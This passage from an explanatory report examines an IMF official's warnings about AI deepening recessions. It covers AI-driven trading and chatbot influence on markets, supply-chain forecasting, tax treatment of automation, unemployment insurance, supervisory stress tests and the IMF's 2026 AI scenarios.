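None of this matters much unless AI controls or guides a large amount of money. In October 2024, five months after the speech, the IMF examined the question in its *Global Financial Stability Report*. Exchange-traded funds that used AI to choose their investments held less than $1 billion in total, a tiny amount by the standards of financial markets. (An exchange-traded fund is a pool of investments whose shares people can buy and sell like those of a company.)

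Gopinath had used a much larger figure in her speech, citing a projection that automated "robo-advisers" would manage $2.3 trillion in 2028. But robo-advisers need not use much AI. A traditional one rebalances its clients' savings by fixed rules, and the IMF's report distinguishes robo-advice from "genuinely AI-driven strategies", which it describes as still in their early stages. The projection therefore gives little indication of how much money self-learning models will control.

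According to the report, algorithms carried out about 70 percent of American share trading, but firms mostly used advanced AI to produce signals for existing systems, in which a person might make the final decision. All the market participants the IMF consulted expected people to remain involved for another three to five years, especially in large decisions. The IMF judged that the risks to financial stability appeared contained for now.

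The IMF offers little evidence from an actual crisis. Three sample AI-run funds traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF took as some sign that AI trading increases under stress. But turnover counts purchases as well as sales, so the figures do not show that the funds moved into safer assets. The funds were also too small to have moved the market.

The report's evidence on older algorithms is more useful. Many trading firms program them to reduce risk or shut down when markets become very volatile, particularly when prices behave in ways that are new to the algorithms. American data suggest that fast traders do pull back at such times. AI could therefore deepen a fall by ceasing to buy, even if it sold nothing, a danger that Gopinath did not mention in the speech.

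Public use of AI has become widespread since then. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey by the financial website Investing.com in which 62 percent of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group report that found 56 percent of adults in Britain had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money. These surveys don't measure how much money is involved, and people who ask a chatbot about a share may ignore its answer.

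The figures for AI-run funds leave out chatbots that place no trades but can still influence millions of people who do. One provider accounted for 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, according to StatCounter figures that Kohli cites. If frightened savers all asked the same chatbot whether to sell, its answer could affect the market more than the actions of any AI-run fund. Kohli estimates that AI agents managing 10 percent of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. The 10 percent share is an assumption, and it is far larger than any share the IMF found in 2024.

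### From the shop to the factory

Gopinath gave little evidence for the other part of her warning, that out-of-date AI forecasts could make production swing too far in both directions. She cited no research on this in the speech, and mentioned only the Covid-19 pandemic as a reminder of how costly supply disruptions can be.

The underlying mechanism is well known, though, and can occur without AI. Economists use the term "bullwhip effect" for the way a small change in what customers buy becomes a large change in what factories make. Suppose a shop and its wholesaler each keep enough stock for two weeks' sales, receive deliveries within the week and assume future sales will match the latest week's. The table shows what happens if customers start buying 90 items a week instead of 100.

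| | Before the fall | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Shop orders from wholesaler | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Wholesaler orders from factory | 100 | 10 | 130 |

In the first week the shop needs 90 items to replace what it sold, but it also wants to cut its stock from 200 to 180, so it orders only 70. The wholesaler's sales fall by 30 percent, and it makes the same kind of adjustment on a larger scale. A 10 percent fall in the shop's sales becomes a 90 percent fall in the factory's orders, which then surge. If the factory has sent workers home or cancelled materials, it cannot meet the larger order, and a shortage follows.

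A forecasting model with out-of-date information could add to these swings. If sales fell to 90 items a week but the model still forecast 100, a manufacturer relying on it would keep making 100 and add ten a week to its unsold stock. After six weeks it would have 60 extra items and would have to cut production well below sales to clear them.

Similar models would make matters worse by leading many companies to make the same mistake. If 100 companies of equal size each misjudge demand by about 10 percent, and their errors are unrelated, most cancel out and the total is wrong by about 1 percent. If all of them use models that err in the same direction, the total is wrong by about 10 percent.

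Supply chains differ from financial markets in ways that weaken the comparison. When prices fall, a fund that sold seems to have been right, but a shop that orders too little soon runs out of stock and has a clear reason to order more. Goods also take days or weeks to make and deliver, which gives managers time to overrule a bad forecast. A shortage can still make itself worse, because worried customers order more than they need and suppliers mistake the extra orders for real demand.

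The human forecasts that AI would replace are often poor. In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cut their orders for computer chips. Demand for cars recovered within months, but by then chip makers had promised much of their capacity to other customers. Better information could have reduced the damage, and AI may help provide it. In the example above, a factory that could see the shop's sales would know customers were still buying 90 items a week, and could keep producing at close to that rate when an order for ten arrived.

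## What safeguards did she propose, and what has become of them?

Most of Gopinath's safeguards would work only if governments adopted them before a recession. A tax change affects companies' future purchases but not the software they bought before the downturn, and supervisors won't have time to learn how banks' trading models work once those models all start selling.

Much of the research behind her advice on tax and workers appeared 18 days after the speech in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), which stud	ied how governments could use taxes and spending to soften the effects of AI. Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, who wrote it, are IMF economists and thank Gopinath for her guidance, but the paper presents their own views, not the IMF's official position.

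### Taxes that favour machines

Suppose investors want a return of 5 percent a year after tax. If an office building has to earn 6.25 percent before tax to give them that, tax takes 1.25 of the 6.25 percentage points, or 20 percent. If software has to earn only 5.26 percent, tax takes about 5 percent. The 20 and 5 percent are marginal effective tax rates, the share of an investment's required pre-tax return that goes to tax when the investment just breaks even. At these rates, a project earning 5.5 percent before tax would be worth doing if it was software but not if it was a building.

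Gopinath named six economies whose tax systems tend to favour automation: Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong. Brollo and colleagues identified them by comparing the tax on software and computer hardware with the tax on buildings in 85 economies. Gopinath did not mention that most of the 85 tax software and hardware more heavily than buildings. Those tax systems already discourage automation a little, and the researchers worry that they could hold back useful AI. Her advice therefore applies to a minority of economies, including the United States, the world's largest.

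The comparison assumes that buildings help workers and software replaces them. The evidence that software replaces workers is reasonable. Brollo and colleagues cite an estimated elasticity of substitution of 1.7, which means that when software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, companies use about 1.7 percent more of it relative to labour. Computer hardware is a less clear case because it tends to replace low-skilled workers and help high-skilled ones. AI can also do either, and because tax officials classify assets by type and useful life, they have no easy way to separate a program that helps an accountant from one that does the accountant's job.

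The United States has since moved further from Gopinath's advice. From 2018, American companies could deduct the full cost of software and hardware from their taxable profit in the year of purchase. This tax break began to shrink in 2023 and was due to disappear, but the tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 restored it permanently.

An immediate deduction can reduce the marginal effective tax rate to zero. A company that spends $100 on software saves $21 at the federal tax rate of 21 percent, so the software costs it $79. If the software earns $5 a year, the company pays $1.05 in tax and keeps $3.95, which is 5 percent of $79, the same return it would earn if there were no tax. The owner of an office building has to spread the deduction over 39 years, so most of the saving comes too late to be worth much.

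However, the 2025 law covers more than automation. It gives the same treatment to machinery, which tends to make workers more productive, and, for a few years, to some new factories. It makes little difference to companies that rent AI by subscription, because they could already deduct the fee immediately, as they do wages. It matters more to companies that buy equipment, including those that buy chips for data centres.

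Brollo and colleagues give practical reasons for Gopinath's opposition to a special tax on AI. Officials would have to define which products count as AI that replaces workers, companies would relabel their purchases, and the software could move abroad. Economists have also long argued that taxes should not influence how firms produce, because such taxes make the whole economy less productive.

The main counterargument is that a firm does not bear the full cost of laying someone off. The worker may be unemployed for months, and other people pay for the benefits. Brollo and colleagues examined this with a model economy with two industries, only one of which automates. Workers who lose their jobs in that industry can move to the other but may need retraining first. In the main version, employment in the automating industry falls by 20 percent over about 15 years, while wages across the economy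 eventually rise by about 15 percent.

The researchers then modeled paying for unemployment benefits with a temporary tax on automation instead of wages. Unemployment rose less, but average wages were lower because firms were less productive. The automation tax left people worse off overall when workers could change industries fairly easily, but better off when moving was very hard, even if the government placed no value on reducing inequality. The case for an AI tax therefore depends on how hard it is for displaced workers to find other work. That difficulty would also prolong the crisis Gopinath warns about.

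In the model, technology advances steadily and there is no recession. If firms have already automated the work and are only waiting to dismiss people, a tax on new automation would come too late. A tax on lay-offs, which Brollo and colleagues mention briefly, would address the dismissals directly. But it would take money from firms when their sales were falling, and it could make them reluctant to hire in the recovery.

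IMF staff still opposed a robot tax in 2026. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, advised governments to avoid such "blunt" taxes and to tax individuals' capital income more effectively. In advanced economies, average tax rates on labour and capital were similar in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher. That gap gives firms a reason to replace workers whether or not software gets special tax treatment.

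### Support for people who lose their jobs

Gopinath's case for more generous unemployment insurance drew on evidence about industrial robots in the United States. Brollo and colleagues compared local labour markets between 2000 and 2007, and divided the states into two halves by the size and maximum duration of their unemployment benefits. Robots reduced wages in both halves, but the loss was about two-thirds smaller in the more generous states. The effect of robots on employment did not depend on how generous the benefits were.

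The researchers think this is because people with better benefits can wait for a job that suits their skills instead of taking the first one available. The effect was strongest among workers without a college degree, so it is unclear how far the result applies to AI, which threatens many graduates. States with generous benefits may also protect workers in other ways. The researchers allowed for differences in population, manufacturing, routine work and competition from China, but not for every difference in labour law.

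In the model, the best policy was to raise unemployment benefits temporarily, by an amount that depended on the unemployment rate. The replacement ratio, which is the benefit as a share of the worker's previous wage, starts at 50 percent, and normal unemployment is 7 percent. Once unemployment is more than 1 percentage point above normal, the ratio rises by 0.6 points for each point that unemployment was above normal in the previous quarter. If unemployment reached 9 percent, the ratio would rise to 51.2 percent, and someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $512 instead of $500.

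The paper's annex lists 0.4 for what appears to be the same factor, which would make the payment $508. The increase is small either way, so governments can learn more from the result about when to raise benefits than about how much to pay.

The temporary increase did better than a permanent increase of 1 percentage point. Both helped unemployed people keep spending, but the permanent increase also weakened the incentive to look for work after the disruption had passed, which raised unemployment and the cost of benefits. In a recession, an automatic rule also avoids the wait for politicians to agree on a new law.

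Raising the replacement ratio might not help the well-paid office workers in Gopinath's scenario, because American states cap weekly benefits. If the cap is $500, a person who earned $2,000 a week gets only a quarter of their wage, and a higher ratio would not change that unless the state also raised the cap.

Unemployment benefits can also run out before employment recovers. Most American states pay them for at most 26 weeks, and most advanced economies stop within a year, while employment in a jobless recovery can take nearly two years to start rising. After the 2008 crisis, Congress extended benefits to as long as 99 weeks in some states, but this required repeated votes.

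Gopinath also suggested wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job. If someone who earned $1,000 a week accepts a job at $700, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay $150 a week for a limited period. This encourages people to return to work sooner and helps those who would gain little from retraining. The United States has tried it for workers aged 50 and over in industries hurt by import competition. In a deep recession it would help fewer people, because they have to find a job before they can claim.

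Her other proposal for workers was more education and training. Singapore, which she praised, gives all adults grants for training throughout their working lives. Brollo and colleagues cite American programmes that trained people for jobs in a particular industry and raised their earnings by 14 to 38 percent in the following year. But experts at an IMF workshop in December 2025 doubted that retraining could be relied on if AI was also shrinking the occupations people retrained for. Barhoumi and colleagues, who wrote up the workshop, again recommended wage insurance and broader benefits. They warned that many people fail to claim such help because the rules are complicated or they feel ashamed.

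All these measures cost the most in a recession, when governments can least afford them. Lay-offs reduce income-tax revenue and increase spending on benefits, and losing a highly paid job reduces revenue more than losing a clerical one. Brollo and colleagues avoided the problem of debt by assuming that a tax on wages covers the cost of benefits in every quarter. A real government would probably borrow, because raising taxes on the remaining workers would reduce their spending and could deepen the recession.

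Borrowing could also become more expensive. Barhoumi and colleagues report an argument that if investors expect AI to bring very rapid growth, interest rates could rise before the growth arrives. For a government with debts equal to a year's GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1 percent of GDP a year.

Gopinath hoped AI could help governments pay for support during a recession. In the text the IMF published, she said that better tax collection with AI could raise revenue by as much as 3 percent of GDP. That would pay for a great deal of support, but only in countries that had improved their tax administration before the recession began.

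### Tests for trading models and supply chains

Gopinath wanted financial firms to disclose how they use AI, where their models come from and what circuit breakers they have. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops trading after a sharp fall. American stock exchanges, for example, pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. She was asking about equivalent rules within firms.

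Disclosure could show supervisors that ten apparently independent funds rent the same model. But supervisors would also need to know at what point each firm's system starts to sell, because in Kohli's simulation, similar rules for limiting losses did more to cause mass selling than a shared AI provider did.

She also proposed stress tests against "events like no other". A supervisor might give a trading model invented data in which many well-paid office workers default on their mortgages, and see what it sells. But testing one firm at a time could miss the main danger, which is that many firms sell at once. Suppose ten funds each hold $10 billion of the same bonds, and each has a model that sells a tenth of its holding when losses reach a set limit. A $1 billion sale looks harmless in a test of one fund. If all ten sell, $10 billion of bonds reach the market together, and the fall in price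 could push every fund past its next limit. A useful test would have to run many firms' models in the same simulated market.

Human oversight has a similar difficulty, because nobody can review each sale if a crisis takes minutes. People can still decide beforehand how much a model may sell in an hour and who has the authority to switch it off. Gopinath added that supervisors needed training to understand such systems.

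Supervisors have studied the danger more than they have acted on it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, which is close to Gopinath's argument. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI. A committee of the British Parliament called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026. Three months later, Barhoumi and colleagues wrote that monitoring the risks would first require better data on financial firms' use of AI.

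By late 2026 the IMF was giving more attention to the money invested in AI. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that the companies that run the largest data centres now account for 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier. The Fund also examined 14 deals in which AI companies invested in or lent to one another. Landymore (2026), in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*, reported that these deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. These figures help supervisors judge how far losses from an AI crash would spread, but not how trading models would behave during one.

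Gopinath also asked companies outside finance to test their AI systems and keep people in charge of them. A manufacturer could check what its forecasting model would order if sales fell by a third in a month. But supply chains have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, so nobody can require a carmaker and its suppliers to run the same test. Companies also have little reason to share their forecasts with competitors, so an error common to all the forecasts could go unnoticed.

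### Tracking AI and planning for a bust

Governments have begun the tracking that Gopinath wanted. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers who give notice of mass lay-offs whether automation was a reason. In November 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a law that would make large companies report AI-related job losses to the Department of Labor.

Reports of this kind would be useful if firms dismissed people as soon as AI could do their work. They would be less informative if Gopinath is right that dismissals come later. A firm that automated a task in 2026 and dismissed the staff when its sales fell in 2028 could truthfully give falling sales as the reason. A firm that stopped recruiting instead of dismissing staff would have no lay-offs to report.

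The IMF's own statements leave AI's effect on jobs unclear. On 12 October 2026 Georgieva said that "we are already seeing some of this impact" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Three days later she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Both statements may be defensible, because vacancies can fall well before unemployment rises. She also cited research from Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

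More has come of Gopinath's request for scenarios. At the December 2025 workshop, about 50 economists and AI experts discussed what would happen over five years if AI spread slowly or very quickly. In the fast scenario, mass job losses led to unpaid household debts and losses at banks, while AI trading increased the risk of herding. This scenario closely resembles Gopinath's account, but the participants did not quantify it, and the disruption began with AI rather than an ordinary recession.

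The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) did include numbers. Deniz Igan, who heads the IMF's work on the world economy, discussed three scenarios for AI in an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (葛, 2026, *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*).

| Scenario | Main assumption | World GDP compared with the IMF's main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI spreads faster and raises productivity by 0.8 percent over ten years | 0.6 percent higher by 2029 |
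| Capacity bottlenecks | Asian hardware makers cannot keep up with demand, which raises prices and delays the gains | 0.2 percent higher by 2029 |
| Market correction | AI's gains disappoint investors, American share prices fall by 20 percent and credit tightens | 1.1 percent lower by 2028 |

In the market correction, GDP would be 1.8 percent below forecast in the United States and 1.7 percent below in the Asian economies that supply AI hardware. In its main forecast, the IMF already assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, and it expects world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. A loss of 1.1 percent by 2028 would therefore slow world growth markedly but probably not stop it.

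News reports gave other figures for the loss. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said global growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. That is hard to reconcile with Igan's figure, because if output ends 2028 only 1.1 percent below forecast, growth that year can be 1.3 points lower only if output was above forecast the year before. AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reported a loss of 0.4 percent of GDP by 2028 from a decline in AI investment, a figure that may leave out the effects of a fall in share prices. Igan's figure is the safest of the three because it came from the official responsible for the work. The IMF stressed that the scenarios were not forecasts and did not say which was most likely.

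The market-correction scenario tests Gopinath's later warning about overpriced AI shares. None of the three scenarios tests her 2024 argument about an ordinary recession that begins after firms have automated much of their office work. To model that case, the IMF would need an estimate of how many people firms still employ to do work that AI could already do. It could not get this estimate from lay-off notices or unemployment figures.
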